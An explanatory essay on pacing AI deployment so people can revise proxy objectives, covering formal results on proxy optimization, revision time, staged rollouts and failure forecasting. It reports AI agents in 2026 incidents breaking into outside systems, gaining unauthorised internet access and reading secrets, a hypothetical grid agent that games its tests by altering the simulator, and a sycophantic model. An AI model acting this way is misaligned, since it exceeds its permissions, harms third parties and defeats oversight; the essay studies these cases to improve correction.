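# Slowing AI deployment so that people can keep correcting its objectives

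## Why the pace of an AI system decides whether its objective can be corrected

Developers give an AI system an objective, usually a score or reward that they train it to increase. The objective covers only part of what people want, and people often discover the rest by seeing what goes wrong once the system is in use. They can then correct the objective. Whether they do so in time depends on how fast the system changes the world and how long they take to notice and respond. Proposals to slow AI deployment aim to keep the system's pace slow enough for people to make these corrections.

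The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that people and machines operate on "two distinct time scales", so criticism of a machine may come long after it could have made a difference. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner could go bankrupt with a stock of bottles nobody will buy before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner is able to switch the factory off, but he lacks the information he needs to decide to do so. Wiener compared this with locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because he receives no signals about where his limbs are.

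### Proxy objectives

A proxy objective is a measurable goal given to a system that covers only part of what people care about. Output was the factory's proxy for profit. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers of language models usually build a proxy reward from human annotations, labels from other AI models, or programs that check answers, and then train the model to increase that reward. What the developers actually want is not observed, and the survey calls the difference between it and the proxy reward the "proxy gap".

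*When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (2026) points out that a reward model can predict its target accurately and still lead to poor results, because the target leaves out something users need or because their preferences have since changed. Fixing this requires an objective revision, not just better prediction. In an objective revision, people change the goal, or the rules and training signals that express it, after seeing what the system does.

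*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that even if a measure correlates with the target across ordinary outcomes, the policy that scores highest on the measure need not be the one that does best on the target. The correlation describes outcomes that people have already seen, whereas a strong optimizer looks for unusual ones. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables will often set the others to extreme values. The Alignment Forum post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* quotes this warning and adds that it is not obviously true in every case, for instance when the objective asks only for plausible values and not for a maximum. A formal model helps to specify when it holds.

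### When optimizing a proxy drains what it omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world by $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$. People value every attribute, so true utility $U(s)$ rises with each one. A constraint $G(s) \le 0$ limits which states are possible, and $G$ also rises with each attribute, so the attributes draw on the same limited resources. Each attribute cannot fall below a floor $b_i$. A human chooses $J < L$ attributes and writes a proxy utility $\tilde{U}$ that depends only on them. An AI system, which the paper calls a "robot", then moves the world step by step towards the highest proxy utility it can reach. The human knows nothing else about how the robot will behave.

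Their Theorem 1 concerns where this process comes to rest. For any continuous proxy that rises with each of its $J$ attributes,

$$s^{(t)} \to s^* \;\Longrightarrow\; s^*_k = b_k \ \text{ for every omitted attribute } k.$$

Every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose the process settled with an omitted attribute above that value. The robot could then lower that attribute a little, put the freed resources into one the proxy includes, and score higher, so the process had not settled.

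That result need not be a disaster, since a floor may be comfortable. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which it is one. Call optimization "$u$-costly" if driving the proxy to its upper limit is bound to bring true utility down to $u$ or lower. The theorem then links two statements, each of which implies the other:

- For every $u$, the set $\{s : G(s) \le 0,\ U(s) \ge u\}$ is compact, that is, closed and bounded.
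- For every $u$, every such proxy and every omitted attribute $k$, there is a level $B$ such that optimization is $u$-costly whenever $b_k < B$.

Compactness here means, loosely, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or unpleasant. Diminishing returns are the typical cause. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as $\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i} / \frac{\partial G}{\partial s_i}$, roughly the utility people gain per unit of shared resource that goes to it. If sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows, the set is compact under some technical conditions. If at least one omitted attribute can also fall far enough, the loss has no limit, and neither a better choice of the $J$ attributes nor a different search method avoids it.

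This argument depends mainly on the shared constraint. If a company could raise advertising revenue without taking attention away from other content, leaving that content out of the objective would do no harm. The model's assumptions make such a gain impossible once the system reaches the limit of its resources.

Experiments with language models show a similar rise and fall, though the mechanism differs. A common test is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model produces $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger $n$ means stronger optimization. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports that, when a learned verifier picked the answer, true quality peaked near $n = 512$ and fell to 0.10 at $n = 2{,}048$, while the verifier's own score kept rising. When the verifier executed the answers instead, quality rose steadily to 0.83. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025),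 in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, explain this kind of fall as a winner's curse: in a large enough pool, the top answer's score is likely to overstate its quality.

The decline is not universal. Khalaf and colleagues call it inevitable in their abstract, but their theorem allows four patterns: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and immediate decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple example of a harmless error: a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant gives the wrong scores but still ranks every answer correctly. Errors become harmful when they favour the behaviour that optimization selects. Developers often don't know beforehand which case they are in, so they have to watch the system and be ready to change it.

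### Revising the objective at intervals

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second set of results, the human returns every $\delta$ units of time, reviews everything that has happened so far, and either keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off.

Coming back to correct the objective is not enough on its own. In any interval, however short, a sufficiently destructive robot might raise a proxy attribute by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ while reducing an omitted one by $1/\varepsilon$. With such a robot, the human can guarantee no better than a gain of zero, by switching it off at once. The paper therefore assumes an *efficient* robot, one that lowers an omitted attribute only as far as raising the proxy requires.

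Under that assumption, Theorem 3 shows how the human can choose a proxy that works near the current state. The human picks the $J$ attributes with the strictly largest sensitivities in that state and uses as the proxy the true utility with all other attributes fixed at their present values. Within some neighbourhood $N$ of the current state, every efficient move that raises this proxy also raises true utility, because resources flow from things people value less at the margin to things they value more. Further out, the marginal values have shifted and the guarantee no longer holds.

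Proposition 4 turns this into a speed limit. A robot that moves at a rate below $\varepsilon$ covers less than $\varepsilon\delta$ between two looks. If

$$\|f\| < \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \text{the ball of radius } \varepsilon\delta \text{ around } s \text{ lies inside } N,$$

where $f$ is the rate at which the state changes, utility improves throughout the interval. The human then chooses a new proxy and the process repeats, until the $J+1$ most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. Speed and interval appear only as a product, so a robot that moves twice as fast needs a human who looks twice as often.

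The assumptions are demanding. Utility must be concave and the constraint convex, which formalizes diminishing returns. The human must see the whole state, including the attributes that the proxy leaves out, and must know which attributes matter most at that moment. The robot must accept the new objective or the off switch without interfering. Seeing the whole state is probably the hardest requirement to meet, because developers tend to leave out the attributes they cannot measure well, and the damage then concentrates in those attributes.

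In the model, each revision is also instantaneous. Real organizations need time to notice a harm, diagnose it, decide what to change, make the change and check it. This *revision time* runs from the start of the harm until the corrected system is in use. Updating a system every hour does little good if each update responds to what the system was doing two weeks earlier.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a remedy that doesn't require limiting the robot's speed, in which the robot leaves unchanged every attribute omitted from its objective. In their model, any gain on a suitable proxy is then a real gain, and combining this restraint with regular revision of the objective leads to the best possible state. But they expect it to remain difficult to build a system that avoids changing a large set of things nobody has listed.

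### A worked example of speed against revision time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue ($A$), engagement quality ($B$), content diversity ($C$) and community well-being ($D$), and

$$U = A + B + C + D, \qquad A^2 + B^2 + C^2 + D^2 \le 100.$$

The constraint represents limited screen space and users' limited attention. The designers choose $A + B$ as the proxy because revenue is easy to measure, while well-being is extremely hard to measure. In the paper's plot, true utility rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. Using any other pair of attributes as the proxy also ends in a loss of true utility.

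Measuring movement along that curve in days requires some assumptions that are not in the paper. Suppose each attribute has a floor of zero, and the system starts at $(1, 1, 7, 7)$, with high diversity and well-being, and moves along the edge of the constraint with $A = B$ and $C = D$. Its path is an arc of a circle, with $A = \sqrt{50}\sin\theta$ and $C = \sqrt{50}\cos\theta$, and utility is $20\sin(\theta + 45^\circ)$. The slow system moves one degree along the arc per day, and the fast system moves ten.

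| Arc travelled | $A$ and $B$ (each) | $C$ and $D$ (each) | Proxy $A+B$ | True utility | Day, slow system | Day, fast system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 14° | 2.7 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 18.4 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 37° | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 37 | 3.7 |
| 74° | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 | 74 | 7.4 |
| 82° | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 82 | 8.2 |

The proxy rises throughout, so a manager who watched only that column would see continuous progress. Up to the peak, the system gains 8 points of revenue and engagement and loses 4 points of diversity and well-being. Over the final 8 degrees, it loses the last 2 points of diversity and well-being and gains only about 0.14 points of proxy.

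By Theorem 3, $A + B$ is exactly the proxy to choose on day 0, so the designers did not start with a careless choice. The sensitivity of each attribute is one over twice its value, which at the start is 1/2 for revenue and engagement and 1/14 for the other two. At the peak all four sensitivities equal 1/10, and after that pursuing the same proxy makes the outcome worse. The right revision at the peak is to stop, since four numbers whose squares add up to 100 cannot sum to more than 20.

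Suppose that people need 14 days to produce a correction, which is an assumed figure rather than a measured one. If the count starts at launch, when diversity and well-being begin to fall, the slow system's utility is 18.4 and still rising when the correction arrives. The fast system finished its entire path on day 8.2, so its utility has already been at 14.1 for almost six days. One could instead start the count at the peak, since users as a whole lose nothing before then. In that case, the slow system's utility has fallen from 20 to 19.4 when the correction arrives, and the fast system's is again 14.1.

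A slower system that nobody corrects still ends at 14.1, but on day 82 instead of day 8. The good period lasts longer, though people also wait 37 days for a peak that the fast system reaches in under four. Slowing a system therefore protects people only if someone then revises its objective. A company that spreads a release over months gains very little from the delay if nobody uses that time to study the attributes its objective omits.

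The safe speed also depends on how long people take to revise the objective. With a revision time of 14 days from launch, a correction arrives by the time utility peaks if the system moves at no more than 2.6 degrees a day, and before utility drops below its starting level if it moves at less than 5.3. Halving the revision time to a week doubles both limits. Better monitoring and quicker decisions can therefore reduce how much a system needs to be slowed, but a revision time that was short enough last year can become too long if systems speed up.

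### Where damage does not come gradually

The example favors the case for slowing in two ways. Utility declines smoothly, so people can notice the decline before the worst happens. The path is also reversible, because a late correction that replaces the proxy with $C + D$ would move the system back along the same arc. In practice, a community that has left a platform may not return so easily.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study harsher conditions, where a fixed objective judges a system by outcomes alone. They prove, under stated assumptions, that a sufficiently capable system pursuing such an objective will end in catastrophe unless the objective carries an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Their bound on this information is the product of two terms. One grows with the number of bits needed to single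 out one safe outcome, and the other is roughly the number of safe outcomes that a contingency plan has to list. Their main theorem makes the strong assumption that knowing how much people value one outcome reveals nothing about how much they value any other. They relax this by letting outcomes fall into clusters of equal value, and argue that the amount of information required stays very large.

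One of their illustrations is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its proxy objective is to have few outages and code that passes simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Every metric the operator sees improves until there is a blackout. Running such an agent at a tenth of the speed helps only if someone uses the extra time to review its changes.

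Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch a particular failure once they have identified it, but nobody can list all the failures in advance. This supports revising the objective as failures appear, provided that people survive the first one in a position to learn from it. Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law: under a mild condition, even a proxy that carries little information can leave people better off than they were at the start, if the system optimizes it weakly enough. Their limit applies to how hard the system optimizes, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's applies to how far it moves between checks. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether continually updating the objective can avert catastrophe.

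### Four ways of slowing a system down

Developers have four main ways to keep a system correctable. In a *staged rollout*, they release it to successively larger or less restricted groups and decide at each step whether to expand, stay at that stage or withdraw the system, so that an error in the objective reaches few people before anyone can notice it. An *autonomy cap* is a fixed limit on what a system may do before a person must check it, and it can apply to time, steps, money, permissions or the number of copies running. *Human sign-off* requires a person to approve specified kinds of action before they happen, which matters most for irreversible actions. A *waiting period* is a set time after training during which a developer may not use a new model for a stated purpose, such as building its successor.

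## Measuring how long a human correction takes

The 14-day revision time in the worked example was only an assumption. A company that wants to choose a safe pace has to measure its own revision time, and it can do so by dividing the total into five steps, each of which ends in an event with a date:

- Noticing ends when someone at the developer sees a sign of the harm.
- Diagnosing ends when people know which system caused the harm and why.
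- Deciding ends when someone with the authority to act chooses a response.
- Changing ends when the new objective, rule or restriction is in place everywhere the system runs.
- Checking ends when tests show that the change works and the corrected system is back in use.

Three incidents from 2026 give an idea of how long these steps take at leading developers. In each, a model that a developer was training or testing internally entered someone else's computer systems.

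In July, agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In June, an OpenAI model assigned to research public spending on skin medicines had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model retrieved internal files and credentials but no individual patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages that an Australian minister released in November. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) covers the government's announcement on 24 September.

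The third case concerns Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Hamit (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that in Anthropic's most serious incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm began | 11 July | 19 June | April (earliest case) |
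| Developer linked it to its own model | 20 July | By 12 August | 23–24 July |
| Developer told those affected | 20 July | 10 September | 27 July |
| Developer's role became public | 21 July | 24 September | 30 July |
| From harm to telling those affected | 9 days | 83 days | At least 88 days |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time. When the model entered the portal, it was still 18 June in the United States, 84 days before 10 September.

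### What lengthens each step

Noticing the problem took most of the time in Anthropic's case. At least 12 weeks passed between the earliest incident and 23 July, when staff saw suspicious transcripts and halted the company's cybersecurity tests. They found all three incidents by the next day and notified the affected organizations three days later, though they were still trying to reach one of them at the end of the month. The evidence had been in the company's records for weeks. O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic acknowledged it could have done more to review its network logs and transcripts.

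Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's review after that intrusion also uncovered the Medicare access, up to 54 days after it happened. Australian government systems had missed the access to the portal, and neither of the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. Hugging Face did detect its intruder, but a developer can't count on affected organizations to do so.

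These figures probably understate how long people take to notice an incident, because incidents that nobody has found yet have no end date and can't be included in an average.

A company can also see the signs of a problem without understanding them. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent use an improvised message board and get internet access that the company had not allowed. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realize how much the agents' communication mattered. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Each company had part of the evidence, but they did not compare credentials until 20 July, when they found that they were probably investigating the same incident.

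Diagnosis can continue after a developer has reported its findings. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. In its public statement later that month, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

People take longer to decide whether to stop a system when nobody has settled in advance who may stop it and on what evidence. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. The intrusion into Hugging Face began two weeks later. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and it plans to specify who decides to pause an activity and who approves restarting it.

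In the Medicare case, OpenAI had documented the incident at least 29 days before it emailed the Australian government. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone at Services Australia began to assess it. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent. Fortune (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act gives developers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident to its AI Office, and two days for the most severe. Those deadlines don't apply to reports to Australia, but late notice anywhere delays the affected organization's own repairs.

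Changing a system can be slow even when the change is to turn it off. On 19 July, an alert reached OpenAI at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. The company reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved. It stopped the remaining training and use of the main model on 25 July, then found and shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July. A company can't tell when a shutdown is complete if it doesn't know where every copy is running. Revising an objective may also require retraining, although restoring an older version can be quicker, as when OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

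Revision time should include checking the repair, as OpenAI's first repair shows. A second alert, on 5 July, led responders to a serious compromise of an internal service. They rebuilt the service and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again on 8 July. If a repair fails, people have to start again from noticing the problem, so the revision time runs until a repair works.

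Most of the Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI. It commissioned an outside investigation from two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). They thought many of the agents had probably disappeared because OpenAI closed the tests without realizing what the agents were doing (Fortune, 2026). This gives little reason to credit a quick correction for ending the attack. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face also cut off the intruder's access on 13 July.

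The intervals in the table are minimum revision times, because none of the three cases includes a date when a corrected version of the same model went into use. The last date in each case is when the developer stopped a model or told someone about it. Both companies paused some training afterwards, and OpenAI still had a significant number of tasks on hold in mid-August.

### What a 30-minute alert shortens

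OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after the company's monitoring system flags concerning activity. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes this pause as automatic, but OpenAI describes it as a step that staff take. Nolan also reports that Anthropic has built a tool that ends a suspicious task before alerting a person.

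An alert shortens only the time it takes to notice a problem. OpenAI's first 30-minute limit starts when the monitoring system flags the activity, which may be long after the harm began. The second 30-minute limit covers how long staff may take to decide on a temporary stop. Neither limit applies to finding the cause, revising the objective or checking the revision. On 27 June, the test continued even though OpenAI had an alert and a rough diagnosis within the day.

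OpenAI says that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, a pause within the hour could have prevented the intrusion. But the company made that judgment knowing what the intrusion looked like, and the next one may look different. The monitoring also looks for specific kinds of behavior, such as unauthorized access, data theft and destructive actions. A recommendation system that slowly harms a community's well-being does none of these things, so people would still have to notice that harm some other way.

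### From revision time to a limit on unsupervised running

Once a company has an estimate of its revision time, it can work out how long to let a system run between checks. Let $H$ be the time from the start of a harm until it becomes irreversible. Let $T$ be the longest the system runs unsupervised, or the interval between two stages of a release. In the worst case, the harm begins just after a check, so nobody sees it for the whole of $T$, and people then need a further period $R$ to correct it. They finish in time only if $T + R < H$, which gives the rule

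$$T < H - R.$$

Here $R$ is the revision time for a harm that begins just as someone checks. It excludes the wait for the next check, which $T$ already covers.

Suppose a company uses an agent to clean up its customer database, and the agent's proxy objective is the number of duplicate records it removes. The agent starts merging the records of different people who share a name. The company keeps backups for 30 days, after which it can't recover the original records, so $H$ is 30 days. To estimate $R$, the company plants a few wrong merges in a test copy and times its staff as they correct them. The total is 20 days: 2 for a reviewer to spot the merges, 5 for engineers to find the cause, 5 for managers to agree on a response, 3 for the engineers to rewrite the rule and restore the records, and 5 for them to test the result.

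The agent should therefore run for less than 10 days between reviews. A weekly review leaves three days to spare, but with a monthly review the company could discover the problem after the backups are gone. If the managers agree in advance on who may approve a correction, cutting that step from 5 days to 1, the limit rises to 14 days. If the company keeps backups for only two weeks to save money, $H$ is shorter than $R$ and no review schedule is safe.

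An automatic alert would remove the wait for the next review, but only for harms the monitor detects. Installing an alert would justify moving to monthly reviews only if the company has good reason to think the monitor can detect a wrong merge.

A reliable way to stop the harm makes a much larger difference. If the reviewer who spots the wrong merges can halt the agent and save the backups the same day, the other steps no longer have to fit within the 30 days, and the limit on $T$ rises to almost 28 days. This works only if halting the system also stops the damage. Credentials that the agents took from Hugging Face remained usable until Hugging Face replaced them, whether or not the agents were still running.

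Some harms leave no time for a correction. During one of Anthropic's tests, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Taking half an hour to issue an alert and another half-hour to decide on a pause would have used up that hour. In a smaller case, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user and removed another customer from a waiting list, then could not undo the removal. For actions like these, $H$ is close to zero, and the company has to prevent them or require approval beforehand.

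Both $H$ and $R$ are uncertain, so it is safer to use a short estimate of $H$ and a long estimate of $R$. A company whose drills took 12, 15 and 20 days should plan for at least 20 days, because staff in a drill usually know that there is something to find.

### Choosing among possible checks

The rule sets the longest safe interval, but many schedules may fit within it. In *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development*, Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues (2026) propose judging an intervention by the delay it causes, the human attention it requires and the opportunity for oversight it creates. They distinguish speed (output per unit of time) from pace (how speed varies over time). A team can let an agent work quickly and still make it wait at a few chosen points.

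The opportunity for oversight is the hardest of these to judge. A person needs enough information to understand a decision and must still be able to change it. Reichel and colleagues give the example of an agent that chooses a software dependency and then builds components and tests around it. Reversing that choice after the work is finished may mean undoing a great deal, but a developer who intervenes too early may not know enough to make a better one.

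In the database example, daily and weekly reviews both satisfy the rule. Suppose each review stops the agent for two hours and takes two hours of one person's time. Daily reviews then stop the agent for 14 hours a week and take 14 hours of the reviewer's time, compared with two hours of each for a weekly review. But with daily reviews, the reviewer may see a wrong merge six days sooner. That matters little if nobody uses the records in the meantime, but a lot if the company is sending out bills based on them.

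There is still little evidence for the proposal. Reichel and colleagues reviewed 20 sources on slowing down software development, 8 academic and 12 non-academic, including blog posts. Most of these sources assume that developers write the code themselves and therefore think about it as they write. An agent may finish the code before anyone has thought about it. The researchers have not run an experiment, and they offer no scale for comparing an hour of delay with an hour of attention or with a better chance to catch a mistake. They plan to compare continuous monitoring, pauses before consequential decisions, and review after the work is done, measuring how well developers can influence the agent's decisions in each case.

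## Releasing a system in stages

In a staged rollout, a small group uses a system before everyone else does. How much this protects people depends largely on choices the developer makes before the rollout begins.

### Designing the stages

The first group should be small enough that the developer can repair whatever goes wrong, and similar enough to later users that the results apply to them too. These aims conflict. Employees are easy to reach and good at reporting faults, but they use a model differently from the public and often give it more access. OpenAI explained in November 2026 that its staff can let a model in internal use reach the wider internet, Slack and the company's code, which raises the risk. Vetted outside partners are a common second group. Because the developer picks partners it trusts, it learns little from them about what a criminal would try.

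The developer then decides which signals to watch. They should differ from the signals used in training, because a model trained to win approval will probably win approval from its first users too, whether or not it serves them well. Complaints, reviews of sampled conversations, and users' answers to follow-up questions weeks later are slower and more expensive to collect, but they can reveal what the proxy objective omits.

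Each stage has to last long enough for the harm to appear and for someone to recognize it. If people examine the results only at the end, the stage must also be short enough to leave time for a correction, as in the database example. When a harm appears too slowly for a stage to meet both conditions, people also have to check the results during the stage.

The conditions for moving to the next stage, and the name of the person who decides, should be written down before any results arrive. Many vague worries would stop a release that needs positive evidence but not one that goes ahead by default unless somebody proves a problem. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Those leaders are also responsible for the company's revenue.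 Outsiders occasionally take part in the decision. In June 2026, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on the Trump administration's recommendation, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*).

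Finally, the developer should keep the previous version ready to run and practice restoring it. OpenAI can now halt further output from its research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop command, but a company whose customers rely on a model also needs a replacement ready when it stops that model.

### What a run of clean uses proves

Suppose each use of a system fails with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ uses is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

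$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Longrightarrow\; p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 uses without a failure, the failure rate could still be one in 1,000. At a million uses a day, that would mean 1,000 failures a day.

| Uses without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible at a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
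| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

A developer can use the same formula to choose the size of the next stage. After a stage with no failures, the developer should be prepared for about 30 failures if the next stage has ten times as many uses, or about 6 if it has twice as many. A company that could repair 6 wrong medical bookings but not 30 should therefore expand more gradually.

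The bound also assumes that people recognize every failure. If they recognize only a fraction $q$, the bound becomes $3/(qn)$. If they recognize one failure in ten, 3,000 uses with no recognized failure are compatible with 10,000 failures a day. Repeated use by the same few people weakens the evidence further, since their uses resemble each other. In September 2026 OpenAI added a similar caution to its safety documentation for one model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), accepting that seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings.

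### Forecasting failures from a small sample

Testers who run each query many times can estimate how often the model fails on it, which a single run can't show. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds to it with a specified bad behavior. Two queries may both get safe answers in a test even though one would produce a harmful answer once in a million attempts and the other once in fifty. Most of the risk comes from queries like the second, and users will send more of them in a larger release.

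Their method converts each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Among the highest scores, the share of queries that score above $\psi$, written $S(\psi)$, approximately follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0.$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. They then set $S(\psi) = 1/n$ to get the score expected from the worst of $n$ queries, $\psi_n = -(\log n + b)/a$, and convert that score back into a probability.

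A hypothetical example shows how fast this can grow. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a $10^{-4}$ probability of eliciting the behavior, and the worst in 1,000 has a $10^{-3}$ probability. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and the method predicts that it will shrink by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a probability of $10^{-2.25}$, or about 0.6%. A developer that had seen no query with a probability above 0.1% would know to expect one of about 2% among 100,000 queries.

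Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a company deciding whether to release a model, but a test that only finds no failures gives no estimate of how bad the worst query will be.

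The forecast depends on the ten highest scores, so a different sample of queries could change it. The experiments tested only increases of up to a thousandfold, and the test queries came from the same source as the later ones, whereas real users find new uses and attackers adapt. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment. This suits a staged rollout because each stage supplies new queries from real users, but someone must first decide which behavior to look for.

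### Harms that need time to appear

Adding users to a short stage does not help the developer detect a harm that develops slowly in each user. Suppose that some people become dependent on an assistant after eight weeks of daily use. A one-week stage with a million daily users produces at least seven million uses, but nobody in it has used the assistant for eight weeks, so $n$ is zero for this harm. The developer would learn more from three thousand people who use it for two months, particularly by comparing them with a similar group without access, because people's habits and moods change over two months anyway.

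Developers may replace a model before such a study can influence its release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 75 days later, on 17 November. An eight-week study that started on the day of the first release would have left 19 days to analyze the results and act on them.

Testing with simulated users can shorten the wait. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety documentation for two other models, includes mental-health tests with simulated users and a test on cases that real users had flagged. A simulation can show dependence only if its designers already understand how dependence develops, so it can complement but not replace a long stage with real people.

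### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it worried that people would misuse the model's fluent text. It published four sizes between February and November 2019, from 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the time between releases allowed the company to analyze risks and benefits as the models grew.

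By the time of that report, OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions already available. It also knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. Two Brown University graduate students with no background in language modeling replicated GPT-2 in August. When OpenAI published the largest version in November, other developers had already released larger models. OpenAI completed the staged release partly to give future developers a full example of one.

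GPT-2's staged release is a weak test of whether releasing a system in stages catches harm. OpenAI could not watch what people did with downloaded copies, so it could recognize only a fraction of any misuse. After the replications, withholding the largest model would have kept it from few capable people. The stages did give researchers several months to study smaller models before OpenAI released the largest.

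### How a flattering model passed its tests

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

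OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to the training signals. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer.

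Before launching the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, had experts converse with the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups. Some experts reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's written principles for its models discourage it. Users in the A/B test liked the new version. OpenAI weighed their approval against the experts' unease and launched the update.

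A larger A/B test would probably have given the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence. The test measured ratings, preferences and usage, so it relied heavily on the kind of approval that the new reward had trained the model to win. In the formula above, $q$ was close to zero, because people who enjoy flattery do not report it as a failure. The experts were the only group who judged the model by something other than that approval, and OpenAI had no rule for how much their judgment should count.

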